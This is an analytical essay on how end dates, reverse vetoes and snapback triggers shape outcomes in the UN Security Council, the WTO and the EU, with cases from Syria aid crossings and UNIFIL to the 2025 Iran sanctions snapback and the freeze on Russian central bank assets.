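The Syria investigators worked jointly for the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, to identify those responsible for attacks. Russia cast its first veto two days before they reported that the Syrian government had used sarin at Khan Shaykhun. After their mandate lapsed, no international body had the power to assign blame until June 2018, when the OPCW's member states voted 82 to 24 to give the organisation that power. They could do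 this because no state has a veto at the OPCW.

Russia proposed renewing the sanctions on Mali for one last year and dismissing the experts, who had criticised both the Malian army and its foreign partners, understood to mean Russia's Wagner mercenaries. Only Russia voted for this draft, while Japan voted against it and thirteen members abstained. Fourteen of the fifteen members had voted for another year of sanctions in one draft or the other, but the sanctions lapsed the next day. The sponsors of the other draft evidently thought that sanctions without independent monitoring were not worthwhile, or that accepting them would invite the same demand elsewhere.

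North Korea is the oddest case, because the two default rules applied to different parts of the same sanctions regime. The sanctions have no end date, but the panel of eight experts that monitored them needed a new mandate every year. Russia wanted the sanctions to have an end date, and when it didn't get one, it vetoed the panel's renewal. The panel had been examining reports of North Korean arms shipments to Russia. Its mandate ended on 30 April 2024. The sanctions remain, and Russia cannot repeal them alone, but no UN body now monitors compliance.

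In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team outside the UN. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The team doesn't need the Council's permission to continue. But all its members are on one side of the dispute, so a government can reject its findings more easily than those of a UN panel that included Russian and Chinese experts.

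### What Russia gained on aid to Syria

The bargaining over a mandate that continued is more revealing than the vetoes that ended others. In July 2014 the Council allowed UN convoys to enter rebel-held parts of Syria from neighbouring countries without the government's consent. The table gives the terms of each later decision.

| Decision | Crossings | Length |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | 4 | 180 days |
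| Five renewals, December 2014 to December 2018 | 4 | 12 months each |
| January 2020 | 2 | 6 months |
| July 2020 | 1 | 12 months |
| July 2021 | 1 | 6 months, then 6 more after a report from the Secretary-General |
| July 2022 | 1 | 6 months |
| January 2023 | 1 | 6 months |
| July 2023 | 0 | Lapsed |

The crossing from Jordan, one of the four, had fallen out of use by 2020 because the government had retaken the south. But losing the crossing from Iraq mattered because the UN had used it to bring medical supplies to the north-east.

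In July 2020 the members traded the number of crossings against the length of the renewal. Russia and China vetoed two drafts that kept both remaining crossings, although thirteen members voted for each. Russia proposed one crossing for six months, and its draft got four votes. The Council then agreed on one crossing, as Russia wanted, but for twelve months, twice as long as Russia had proposed. In 2021 and 2022 Russia also obtained wording that supported repairing basic services and sending more aid through government-held territory.

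This resembles the three-state example of a monitoring mission, in which the state that wanted the smallest mission gained from an end date. With aid about to stop, the other members would accept almost any crossing rather than none. Their bargaining position was weaker in winter, and the six-month terms of 2020 and 2022 each expired in either July or January.

By July 2023, a lapse no longer meant that all UN aid from Turkey would stop, because the Syrian government had agreed to open two other crossings after the February earthquake. On paper, the dispute was about the length of the renewal, with the sponsors asking for nine months and Russia offering six. Russia vetoed the sponsors' draft, only Russia and China voted for Russia's, and the mandate ended after nine years. Two days later Syria offered to let the UN use the main crossing for six months, on conditions that the UN at first found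 unacceptable. Convoys returned in September with the Syrian government's permission, as Russia had wanted all along.

The United States has used a renewal date in the same way. On 30 June 2002 it vetoed an extension of the UN police mission in Bosnia, which thirteen Council members supported and one abstained on. It wanted to protect American peacekeepers from the International Criminal Court, which came into being the next day, and did not object to the mission itself. On 12 July the Council exempted peacekeepers from states outside the court for twelve months, and it renewed the Bosnia mission the same day. The Council extended the exemption once. In June 2004, after photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, the United States could not get the nine votes needed for another extension and withdrew its draft, so the exemption lapsed.

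### Closing the force in Lebanon

The Council set an end date for the UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL) without any government casting a veto. It had sent the force in 1978 to confirm an Israeli withdrawal, and enlarged it in Resolution 1701 after the 2006 war between Israel and the armed group Hezbollah. For years the Council renewed the mandate every August. In 2025 the United States and Israel considered the force ineffective and would agree only to a final extension, while France and Lebanon wanted it to stay. L'Orient Today's *UN Security Council renews Lebanon peacekeeping mission until end of 2026* (2025) describes the result as a compromise. Resolution 2790 extended the mandate by sixteen months, to 31 December 2026, and gave the force another year to leave.

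The vote was unanimous, but several members had reservations. According to the United Nations' *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2790 (2025), Security Council Extends Mandate* (2025), China blamed "the stubborn insistence of a permanent member" for the decision. Britain regretted that the Council had no evidence-based assessment of what withdrawal would do. Greece would have preferred to tie the ending to conditions, and Pakistan reminded members that Lebanon had not asked for it. They voted yes because the alternative was an American veto, which would have left the force without a mandate within days.

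The United States considered both UNIFIL and the UN mission in Kosovo ineffective or outdated, and several other permanent members disagreed. The Kosovo mission has no end date and remains open, while UNIFIL, the much larger force in Lebanon, needed regular renewal and is closing. This difference in default rules is probably the main reason for the different outcomes, though Israel also pressed much harder to end UNIFIL than anyone has to end the Kosovo mission.

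On 2 March 2026 Hezbollah fired on Israel after American and Israeli attacks on Iran, and Israel responded with air strikes and a ground operation in southern Lebanon. Security Council Report's *Lebanon* (2026) cites a Lebanese government count of 4,230 people killed by late June and reports that attacks had killed seven UNIFIL peacekeepers. Several Council members saw the fighting as evidence that the UN should keep a presence there, but the United States seemed unwilling to reconsider.

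In the United Nations' *Letter dated 1 June 2026 from the Secretary-General* (2026), António Guterres set out options for what might follow UNIFIL, as the Security Council had requested in Resolution 2790. They ranged from a force of about 1,980 uniformed personnel, which could do only limited monitoring, to one of about 5,525, which could verify violations and place itself between the parties. All the options would need a new resolution. On 26 June, Israel, Lebanon and the United States signed a framework agreement that gave the UN no role.

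Pressure to keep the force grew as the date approached. Eichner and Ben Ari (2026), in *France pushes to keep UNIFIL in Lebanon as US rejects extension*, reported that a closed meeting in early September had reopened the argument. Later that month Lebanon's ambassador called the withdrawal premature, according to Massoud (2026), in *Lebanon urges UN to reconsider 'premature' Unifil withdrawal*. In November all fifteen Council members reaffirmed their support for UNIFIL. When reporters asked the Council's president, Latvia's ambassador, whether that meant support beyond 31 December, she declined to comment, according to Naharnet's *UN reaffirms support for force in southern Lebanon* (2026).

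France has since been working on a narrower proposal. Resolution 2790 already lets the force protect UN staff and convoys, keep watch near its positions and help protect civilians while it withdraws, according to Security Council Report (2025). Ali (2026), in *France drafting UN resolution to extend some UNIFIL duties, Lebanese PM says*, reported that the French draft would also let it clear mines, escort aid convoys and monitor violations, and that Lebanon's prime minister, Nawaf Salam, said Washington was open to considering the draft. MTV Lebanon's *صيغة فرنسية لـ"ما بعد اليونيفيل"... هذا ما تتضمّنه* adds that the draft would delay full withdrawal by six months, and that France meant to show it to the permanent members first to avoid a veto.

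By 3 December France was trying to reconcile its text with the June framework, according to *France Aims to Merge US-Israel-Lebanon Deal With UNSC Resolution 1701* (2026). NEWSru.co.il's *31 декабря мандат миротворческой миссии UNIFIL истекает, и она покинет Ливан* (2026) reported the same day that the mandate was still due to expire on 31 December. Because the United States can wait for the mandate to expire, France now has to fit a UN mandate to an American-brokered agreement that leaves the UN out.

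Greece's idea of ending the force when conditions allowed would have avoided a date that no longer suits events. But someone would have had to judge the conditions, and if that was the Council, France could have indefinitely blocked a finding that they had been met, much as the United States did with Iraq.

### The Board of Peace

The Board of Peace, an organisation set up to oversee the ceasefire and reconstruction in Gaza, needs two renewals, and one man decides one of them. The other is up to the Security Council, which endorsed the Board in Resolution 2803 of November 2025, with thirteen votes in favour and China and Russia abstaining. The resolution authorises the Board and an international stabilisation force until 31 December 2027. This is an ordinary sunset clause, so an extension will need nine votes and no veto.

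The Board also has its own charter. Just Security's *Expert Q&A on the Charter of the Board of Peace* notes that the White House announced President Trump's ratification of it in January 2026 but did not include the text. The Times of Israel published a copy that was attached to the invitations to world leaders, in *'Peace requires departing from institutions that too often failed'*. The charter doesn't mention Gaza, and its first article lets the Board work in any area "affected or threatened by conflict". As Just Security points out, this is a general mandate.

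Under the dissolution clause, quoted by Foley in The Christian Post, the chairman can dissolve the Board whenever he "considers necessary or appropriate". The Board also dissolves at the end of every odd-numbered year unless he renews it by 21 November of that year. The members have no vote on either decision.

Trump is the chairman, and under the charter someone else can take over only if he resigns or becomes incapacitated. A US official told Al-Monitor (2026) that he could stay on after leaving the White House. The first renewal falls in November 2027, while he is still president. At the second, in November 2029, he could decide as a private citizen whether the international organisation continues to exist.

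The Board will keep its authority in Gaza into 2028 only if the chairman renews the Board and the Council renews its authorisation. The chairman or any one of the Council's five permanent members can therefore end that authority. The chairman has to decide forty days before the authorisation runs out, possibly without knowing how the Council will vote. If he renews the Board and the Council doesn't act, the Board will survive as an organisation but lose its UN authority in Gaza. If only the Council acts, no Board will be left to use the authorisation.

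Little has happened on the ground while the authorised period has been running. In mid-November 2026 the Board warned the Council that the ceasefire was at risk without swift action (Associated Press, *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza, warning of ceasefire collapse*, 2026). On 30 November its chief representative, Nickolay Mladenov, blamed both Hamas and Israel for delays but welcomed Israel's decision to allow the stabilisation force to make its first deployment (Lee and Magdy, *Board of Peace officials are briefing Trump and UN on Gaza developments*, 2026). By then, almost half of the authorised period had passed. A government that sends troops now has thirteen months of legal cover and must guess whether six parties will all want to continue.

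### Do end dates reward obstruction?

Critics of end dates can point to Syria. Russia could let aid deliveries there stop without offering a better plan or winning a majority, and at most renewals after 2019 it got something for agreeing to continue them. End dates also gave Russia power over people who were investigating it or its partners, in Syria, Mali and North Korea. Yearly renewal is a poor rule for investigations because it lets a suspect's ally dismiss the investigator.

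Supporters of end dates usually reply that they require the Council's members to show that they still consent. This argument has some force for measures that bind or harm others. If a permanent member no longer thinks an embargo is justified, its earlier vote is a weak reason for obliging every UN member to keep enforcing it. But any one permanent member can block a renewal, and in every failed renewal in the table, at least ten members wanted to continue. The people who lose aid or monitoring, such as the Syrians who depended on the convoys, have no vote.

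A better defence is that some of these mandates would never have existed without an end date. Russia voted for the Syrian chemical weapons investigation in 2015, when it was to last one year, and very probably would not have accepted a permanent one. If so, the end date made two years of findings possible when the alternative was probably no UN investigation. Russia here resembles the hesitant member in Dziuda and Loeper's model, who agrees to a measure because it will be able to get out. The argument is weaker for North Korea, where Russia had accepted sanctions with no end date.

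Longer terms would reduce the damage. The aid mandate for Syria came up for renewal eleven times in nine years. With three-year terms, it would have come up three times. But a member who expects to gain from the next renewal has little reason to agree to a longer term.

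## The Iran snapback clause and its use in 2025

In 2015 the permanent members of the Security Council agreed to a clause that could restore UN sanctions on Iran within thirty days of one government's notice. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council had passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, and the sanctions they imposed had no end date. As Galbraith points out, Iran had to negotiate while the United States held a reverse veto over those sanctions. Once the Council lifted them, the advantage would pass to Russia and China, since either could veto an attempt to reimpose them. The governments that trusted Iran least would not give up the sanctions on those terms.

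Iran, the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in Vienna on 14 July 2015. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Six days later the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2231, which put the UN's part of the agreement into effect.

### How the clause works

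The resolution sets out the following steps:

1. Paragraph 7 ended the six old resolutions once the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, reported that Iran had taken certain agreed actions. The agency did so in January 2016.
2. Under paragraph 11, any state taking part in the JCPOA could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance" of the deal.
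3. The Council then had thirty days to vote on a resolution to keep the old sanctions lifted. If no member submitted a draft within ten days, the Council's president had to submit one.
4. Under paragraph 12, if the Council didn't adopt that resolution, the six old resolutions would apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.
5. Paragraph 13 let the notifying state stop the process by withdrawing its notice in time.
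6. Under paragraph 8, if nobody completed these steps within ten years, Resolution 2231 would expire on 18 October 2025. The old sanctions would stay lifted and the Council would close its file on Iran's nuclear programme.

Normally, a government that wants to restore sanctions must propose them, and any permanent member can veto the proposal. Under paragraph 11, the Council instead votes on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so a veto restores them. Sievers and Daws call this a "mirror image" of the usual vote. In effect, the notice makes the sanctions relief expire after thirty days unless the Council votes to continue it.

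A permanent member of the Security Council can end the relief alone, because it can give notice and then veto the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Germany and Iran can also give notice, but they have no veto, so the relief would continue if nine members voted to keep it and no permanent member voted against. Galbraith's statement that the clause effectively lets any of seven states end the relief, including, in theory, Iran itself, is therefore slightly too strong for those two.

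John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, objected that the clause set a precedent for getting around the vetoes of the five permanent members, especially the US veto. Sievers and Daws reply that any of the five could have vetoed Resolution 2231 and could veto a similar clause in future. The Council could not create such a clause by a procedural vote either, since taking away a permanent member's veto would require amending the Charter.

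### Why negotiators accept a trigger

In Galbraith's terms, the activator in Resolution 2231 is any participating state, the standard is that state's belief that there has been significant non-performance, and the delay is thirty days. Drafters can trade these off. In her example, a clause that gives the Secretary-General wide discretion and takes effect after a week might be used about as readily as one that requires activation by two permanent members, a specific finding and a two-month delay.

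A trigger reassures a hesitant state much as an end date does, but it is more flexible. If the relief for Iran had needed renewal every year, the United States could have vetoed it even while Iran complied, and Iran would have had less reason to dismantle anything. The trigger let the relief run for years while still allowing skeptical governments to respond to a breach at any time. It also gave those governments influence even when they didn't use it, since Iran had to take their complaints seriously.

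Galbraith did not expect such low thresholds to become normal, partly because a hesitant state may accept a higher threshold in exchange for a favour on another issue. She also expected states to use discretionary triggers rarely, because a state that acts alone takes all the blame.

Galbraith argues that the Council may lawfully give someone else the power to end a measure, because it already lets states and officials decide how to carry out its resolutions, including how to use force. Someone with the power to end a measure can misuse it only once, while someone carrying out a mandate can exceed it in many unpredictable ways. This argument applies less well to Resolution 2231 than to most powers of this kind, because ending the sanctions relief also revived six sets of demands and restrictions. Galbraith acknowledges this but still considers the snapback clause lawful.

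Galbraith argues that a trigger must offer some protection against arbitrary use. A supermajority of the Council provides that protection by itself because many governments have to agree, but a trigger held by a single state needs a stricter standard. Resolution 2231 refers only to what the state "believes", which Galbraith reads as requiring a belief held in good faith. She thinks the clause meets her condition with "little room to spare". If a state plainly lacked such a belief, other states could treat its notice as ineffective and decline to restore the sanctions.

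Galbraith recommends that most future resolutions require more than one state to pull the trigger. She still considers a single-state trigger fairer than the reverse veto, because a state can use the reverse veto without meeting any standard or waiting for any period.

### The American attempt of 2020

The United States was the first government to try the clause, although it had already left the deal. President Trump withdrew from the JCPOA in May 2018 and brought back American sanctions. In 2020 his administration wanted to extend a UN arms embargo on Iran that was due to expire that October. On 14 August its draft Security Council resolution got only two votes in favour, from the United States and the Dominican Republic. Russia and China voted against it, and eleven members abstained.

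On 20 August 2020 the Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, notified the Council of significant non-performance by Iran. He argued that Resolution 2231 named the United States as a participant and did not remove that status from a state that left the deal. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members disagreed, including Britain, France and Germany (then an elected member). They said the United States had lost that status by publicly ending its participation.

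No member submitted a draft, and Indonesia's ambassador, then president of the Council, declined to act on the notice. The United States nevertheless declared in September that the sanctions had returned. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that he could not act while the position was uncertain, and nearly all other governments carried on as before. The Biden administration withdrew the American claim in February 2021.

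The snapback clause was supposed to be automatic, but somebody still had to recognise the notice as valid, and Resolution 2231 did not assign that decision to anyone.

### August and September 2025

By 2025 Iran had long exceeded the deal's limits on its nuclear programme, and in June Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The resolution was due to expire in October. A notice given after mid-September might have been too late, because its thirty-day period would have run past the expiry date. The foreign ministers of France, Germany and Britain sent their notice on 28 August (Security Council Report, 2025).

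The three governments first tried to use the threat to bargain. They offered to extend Resolution 2231 if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, dealt with concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. On 9 September Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo. France considered the agreement insufficient because Iran still hadn't disclosed the location of about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium.

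No member had submitted the required draft within ten days, so South Korea, which held the Council presidency, introduced one on 8 September (Security Council Report, 2025). On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*).

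A week later Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026, to allow more time for talks. The vote had the same result, with four in favour, nine against and two abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The thirty days ended on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

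Neither draft came near the nine votes it needed, so the opposing votes of Britain, France and the United States didn't count as vetoes. The default rule still changed the outcome. If the nine members that voted against the drafts had instead proposed new sanctions, they would have had just enough votes, but Russia or China could have vetoed the proposal and the sanctions relief would have continued.

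### Would a higher threshold have worked?

The two attempts provide a rough test of Galbraith's preference for higher thresholds and Caron's idea that a supermajority should be able to end a measure. In the table, governments are assumed to take the same positions under each rule, and a 2025 vote against the relief counts as a vote to restore the sanctions.

| Who must agree to restore the sanctions | 2020 attempt | 2025 attempt |
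|---|---|---|
| One participating state, as in Resolution 2231 | Most members rejected the notice | Sanctions restored |
| Two permanent members | Not met | Met by Britain and France |
| Nine Council members, without a veto | Not met | Just met |
| Twelve Council members | Not met | Three votes short |

Requiring two permanent members would have avoided the confusion of 2020 without preventing the restoration in 2025. With a threshold of twelve votes, the sanctions would have stayed lifted in both years. The United States would hardly have accepted that in 2015, when the Obama administration was telling Americans that it could restore the sanctions on its own. Caron's clause suits a government worried about being trapped in a measure most others have abandoned, but the Western governments were worried about being outvoted or vetoed.

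### Was the notice valid?

Russia and China say the 2025 notice had no legal effect. After the second September vote, Russia's representative told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." RFE/RL (2025) also quotes him calling any attempt to revive the old resolutions "null and void".

One of Russia's arguments is that the Europeans never exhausted the JCPOA's dispute process, which a participant should use before going to the Council. The process lasts up to 35 days unless the parties extend it. The Europeans had started it in January 2020, but it had produced no settlement. Britain replied that Resolution 2231 requires only a notification by a participant that believes there has been significant non-performance. The resolution's text supports Britain, because paragraph 10 only encourages the parties to settle disputes through the deal's own procedures.

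Russia also called the three governments "chronic violators" of the deal, implying that they had lost the right to enforce it. The complaint has some basis, since in October 2023 the three governments kept sanctions they were due to lift. They cited Iran's own breaches, which began after the United States left the deal. China blames the whole crisis on the American withdrawal, which it says left Iran no choice but to reduce its compliance. Iran denies any breach and calls the notice "legally void, politically reckless and procedurally flawed".

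France answered that Iran had stopped carrying out its commitments in 2019 and that successive IAEA reports documented the results. That is strong evidence of a good-faith belief, which is the test Galbraith proposed. It is harder to settle whether a state can lose the right to use the trigger through its own conduct. Resolution 2231 contains no such condition, and if drafters had added one, almost any target could have used it to contest almost any notice. On balance, the European position is stronger in law, though the fairness complaint is more than a pretext.

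The UN Secretariat accepted the result this time. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*, the Secretariat considers that the sanctions have applied again since 27 September 2025, and the UN has restored the sanctions list and the website of the committee that oversees them. Russia called the Secretariat's position "erroneous and unlawful". In 2020, when the Secretary-General declined to act, the United States had the support of almost no other Council member. In 2025 the Europeans were undoubtedly still participants, the Council held the required vote, and nine members sided with them.

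Russia and China maintain that Resolution 2231 expired as scheduled on 18 October 2025. If they are right, no UN sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme remain and the Council has finished considering the issue. Both sides can base their positions on the same resolution.

### The committee and the missing experts

The old resolutions brought back two supporting bodies with different default rules. The 1737 Committee, named after the resolution that created it, consists of all fifteen Council members and is supposed to oversee the sanctions. According to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*, the committee has no fixed term. The committee's panel of experts, which is supposed to investigate violations, needs regular renewal.

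The committee formally exists, but by June 2026 it hadn't met or agreed on a chair, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). Russia and China apparently blocked the committee's reports to the Council, an American update to the sanctions list and the eight experts whom the UN's political chief had proposed. The committee considered thirteen requests to exempt money from the asset freeze and objected to none. Russia and China answered these requests with letters denying that the committee existed.

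Because members could not agree on who should chair the 1737 Committee, they also couldn't settle the 2026 chairs of the Council's other subsidiary bodies, including those that had nothing to do with Iran. In August, Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that members still had no agreement.

The majority could at least hold public meetings, since the agenda is a procedural matter. In March and June 2026, Russia forced a vote on whether the Council should discuss the committee's work, and lost by eleven to two with two abstentions. But the committee itself decides by consensus, so in June the members met to discuss a report they could not adopt. Liberia proposed that the Secretariat temporarily take over the reporting.

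On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for another year. Russia and China, which held that the panel no longer existed, vetoed the draft. Eleven members supported it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) explains that the panel had no members all year because the Council has to agree on them by consensus. The mandate was due to expire on 26 September, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*.

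The result resembles the one for North Korea, where the sanctions continue but nobody at the UN monitors them. The American response was similar too. At the start of October, the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the Iran sanctions, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026).

### Who applies the sanctions

The European Union, Britain, Japan and Turkey restored measures against Iran within days of the deadline. In June 2026 France, Britain, the United States, Bahrain, Denmark, Greece, Latvia and the United Arab Emirates called on all UN members to apply the sanctions in full (Arab News, *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile*, 2026). Russia and China say they are not bound by the sanctions. An editorial from VOA, the US government's broadcaster, alleges that Russia has repeatedly acquired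 short-range missiles from Iran and supplied it with attack helicopters in January 2026, in breach of the restored resolutions. Without a panel of experts, the UN has no independent body to check such claims.

The absence of Russia and China matters a great deal for an arms embargo, because they are the most likely suppliers of advanced weapons to Iran. But a bank in Tokyo or Istanbul may have to freeze an Iranian account even if Russia objects. The economic effect is hard to isolate because the UN measures do not ban Iran's oil exports, and much broader American sanctions were already in force before September 2025.

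The 2025 snapback is the only time that states have completed such a trigger at the Council, so it is weak evidence about triggers in general. The procedure worked as its drafters intended, since two permanent members that opposed the sanctions could not stop their legal return. Compliance, however, depended on whether those two governments accepted the result. Such a clause also restores only the legal ban, and the people who monitor it must be appointed separately.

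### Ending the restored sanctions

If the notice was valid, the Council's pre-2015 sanctions resolutions on Iran are back in force. They have no end date, and the ten-year expiry in Resolution 2231 can't remove them because the snapback cancelled that expiry. Under the old resolutions, the Council is to end the sanctions once it determines that Iran has met its demands. As with Iraq, any permanent member can veto that finding, and no trigger lets a single government lift the sanctions, so they can end only if all five permanent members acquiesce.

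This already complicates diplomacy. After Israel and the United States attacked Iran in February 2026, Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum on 14 June that opened sixty days of negotiations. Iran wanted economic relief, and Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) describes a way to provide it that would need the divided Council's approval. The United States can lift its own sanctions, but it can't promise that the UN sanctions will end, because Britain or France could veto their repeal. By triggering snapback, Britain and France gained a reverse veto over an agreement they may have no part in negotiating.

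The drafters could have limited this by having the sanctions return for a fixed period, such as two years at a time. But Russia or China could then have vetoed the first renewal, which would have made the pressure only temporary. Having the sanctions return without an end date made the threat stronger in 2015, but it also made the sanctions harder to trade away later.

Russia and China want the sanctions gone, but voting in the Council to repeal them would concede that the sanctions had returned. A resolution worded like the one on Rhodesia in 1979 might avoid this. The Council then asked states to stop applying their measures without ruling on whether the legal duty to apply them had already lapsed.

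## Institutions that have used both default rules

The UN missions in Kosovo and Lebanon differed in size, danger and how strongly anyone wanted them closed, as well as in their default rules. Cases where much the same members did the same job first under one rule and then under the other are more useful for comparison. These include trade disputes, the European Union's freeze on Russian central bank assets and the UN's counter-terrorism blacklist. Other things changed at the same time in each case, so none fully isolates the effect of the rule.

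| Institution | Earlier rule | Later rule | Who lost a veto | Who gained one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade disputes, changed in 1995 | A ruling took effect only if all members accepted it | A ruling takes effect unless all members reject it | The losing government | The winning government |
| EU freeze on Russian assets, changed in 2025 | The freeze lapsed unless all 27 governments renewed it every six months | The freeze continues until a qualified majority ends it | Any government that wanted the freeze to end | The European Commission |
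| UN counter-terrorism list, changed in 2011 | A name stayed on unless all 15 committee members agreed to remove it | A name comes off on the Ombudsperson's advice unless all 15 object or one refers the case upwards | Any member that wanted to keep the name | Any member that wanted to remove it |

### Trade rulings before and after 1995

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, a government could complain that another had broken the trade rules. A panel of experts then wrote a report, which became binding only if the members adopted it by consensus. The losing government was one of those members, so it could block the ruling against it.

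Governments blocked rulings less often than one might expect. The legal scholar Robert Hudec counted 207 complaints between 1948 and 1989, of which 88 led to a ruling, and estimated that about nine in ten valid complaints ended with at least partial satisfaction. A government that expected to bring complaints of its own had reason to accept some defeats. But blocking became more common in the 1980s and early 1990s, and no count can include complaints that governments never brought because they expected the other side to block the result.

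The World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in January 1995 with the opposite default. Its Dispute Settlement Body, on which every member sits, uses reverse consensus, which means it adopts a panel report unless there is a consensus to reject it. The government that won the case would have to join that consensus, and no winning government has ever done so.

Much the same rule applies to setting up a panel. On 24 November 2026 the United States refused Brazil's request for a panel on American tariffs, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). A defendant can refuse only once, so if Brazil asks again, the panel will go ahead unless every member, including Brazil, objects.

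The banana dispute shows the difference clearly. GATT panels ruled against the European Community's import rules in 1993 and 1994, and the Community blocked both reports. When Ecuador, the United States and others brought a similar complaint to the WTO, the Community lost again, and the ruling became binding over its objections in September 1997. In 1999 the WTO let the United States retaliate with duties on $191.4 million of European goods a year. Reverse consensus had produced a binding ruling fairly quickly, but compliance was very slow, and the two sides didn't settle until December 2009.

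| Period | Complaints | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| GATT, 1948–1989 | 207 | 5 |
| WTO with a working appeals body, 1995–2019 | 593 | 24 |
| WTO without one, 2020 to November 2026 | At least 53 | 8 |

The last row is based on the WTO's case numbers, which had reached 646 with Brazil's complaint. The new default probably explains only part of the rise after 1995. The WTO also had more members than the GATT had for most of its history, its agreements covered services and intellectual property, and its procedure had deadlines. The fall after 2019 also has several possible causes, including the pandemic.

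### Appointments to the Appellate Body

In 1995 governments gave up the power to block rulings and got a right of appeal instead. The Appellate Body had seven members serving four-year terms, and three of them heard each case. JURIST's *US blockage of judges disables World Trade Organization appeals court* (2019) explains that appointments still needed consensus, so a single formal objection could block an appointment.

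The Obama administration refused a second term to one Appellate Body member in 2016, and from 2017 the Trump administration refused every appointment and renewal. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended, which left too few to hear a new case. The last member's term ended in November 2020. Howse notes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that the Biden administration didn't reverse the policy.

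The Dispute Settlement Body can't adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, and with nobody to hear appeals, an appeal never ends. A losing government can therefore block a ruling by appealing it, much as it could block one before 1995. Governments have done this with more than twenty panel reports. In February 2026 the United States appealed its loss in a case over tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act, on the same day that it blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time (Kanth (2026), in *WTO*).

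By 24 November the count had reached 102. Colombia presented the proposal to fill the vacancies on behalf of 132 members, and the United States again refused. The United States complains that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

The American position has more logic than the vote count suggests. Under reverse consensus, members had no practical way to correct an appeal ruling they thought wrong. The winner could always block its rejection, and a formal reinterpretation of the agreements needs three quarters of the members. Appointments were one of the few relevant decisions the United States could still block alone. But refusing them is much cruder than the old GATT veto. Blocking a report affected one dispute, whereas the American refusals have left every WTO member without a working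 appeal.

Reverse consensus still applies whenever nobody appeals. Because the losing party can still block a panel report by appealing, parties now bargain over these reports. The Office of the US Trade Representative's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) describes a case in which both parties wanted to keep a panel report in reserve while they talked. Either could later request its adoption by reverse consensus, which the statement calls negative consensus, unless one of them appealed first. China and Türkiye are in a similar position over Turkish measures on electric vehicles. Their panel report came out in July 2026, and they have postponed its adoption until at least 17 December.

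Some WTO members have agreed to send appeals in disputes between themselves to arbitrators. This restores binding rulings without American consent, but only among the members that join. Members have also discussed making panel reports final, which would stop governments from blocking rulings by appealing them but would also remove the right to appeal that governments gained as a safeguard in 1995.

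### The EU freeze on Russian assets

The EU froze the Russian central bank's assets in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The freeze covers about €210 billion, including €185 billion at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels (Liboreiro, 2025, *EU triggers emergency clause to indefinitely immobilise Russian assets*). Under the EU's foreign-policy rules, all 27 governments had to agree every six months to renew the freeze, so Hungary or any other member could have released the money by refusing.

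By late 2025 that risk looked more serious. An American draft peace plan proposed using the assets for the commercial benefit of the United States and Russia, while the European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted to use them to back a loan to Ukraine. The loan would have been hard to arrange if any one government had a chance twice a year to release the assets backing it.

On 12 December 2025 the Council of the EU adopted a new ban under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. This article covers economic emergencies and requires only a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 member governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Cook (2025) reports that the aim was to prevent obstruction by Hungary and Slovakia.

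Both governments voted against it, and Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, called it unlawful. According to Kreilinger's *Article 122 TFEU* (2025), Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta supported it but reportedly added a statement that it should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) describes the ban as temporary but gives it no end date. It is to stop applying once three conditions hold:

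- Russia has ended its war of aggression.
- Russia has paid Ukraine enough reparations for reconstruction without economic harm to the EU.
- Russia's actions no longer pose a serious risk of severe difficulties to the European economy.

The next paragraph of the regulation requires the Council to wind down the ban by amending the regulation, on a proposal from the Commission. The ban therefore ends only if a majority acts, although the text sounds as if it ends automatically. The Security Council's clause on Iraqi oil exports worked in much the same way. The Commission must also review the ban every year, with the first review due by 31 December 2026, but the ban continues whatever the review finds unless the Council acts.

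Under this change, no government can end the freeze or keep it in place alone. Blocking a proposal to end it takes thirteen governments, or at least four that represent more than 35% of the EU's population, such as Germany, France, Poland and any fourth member. The Commission, unlike any single government, can keep the freeze in place alone, because the Council can't vote to end it until the Commission proposes doing so.

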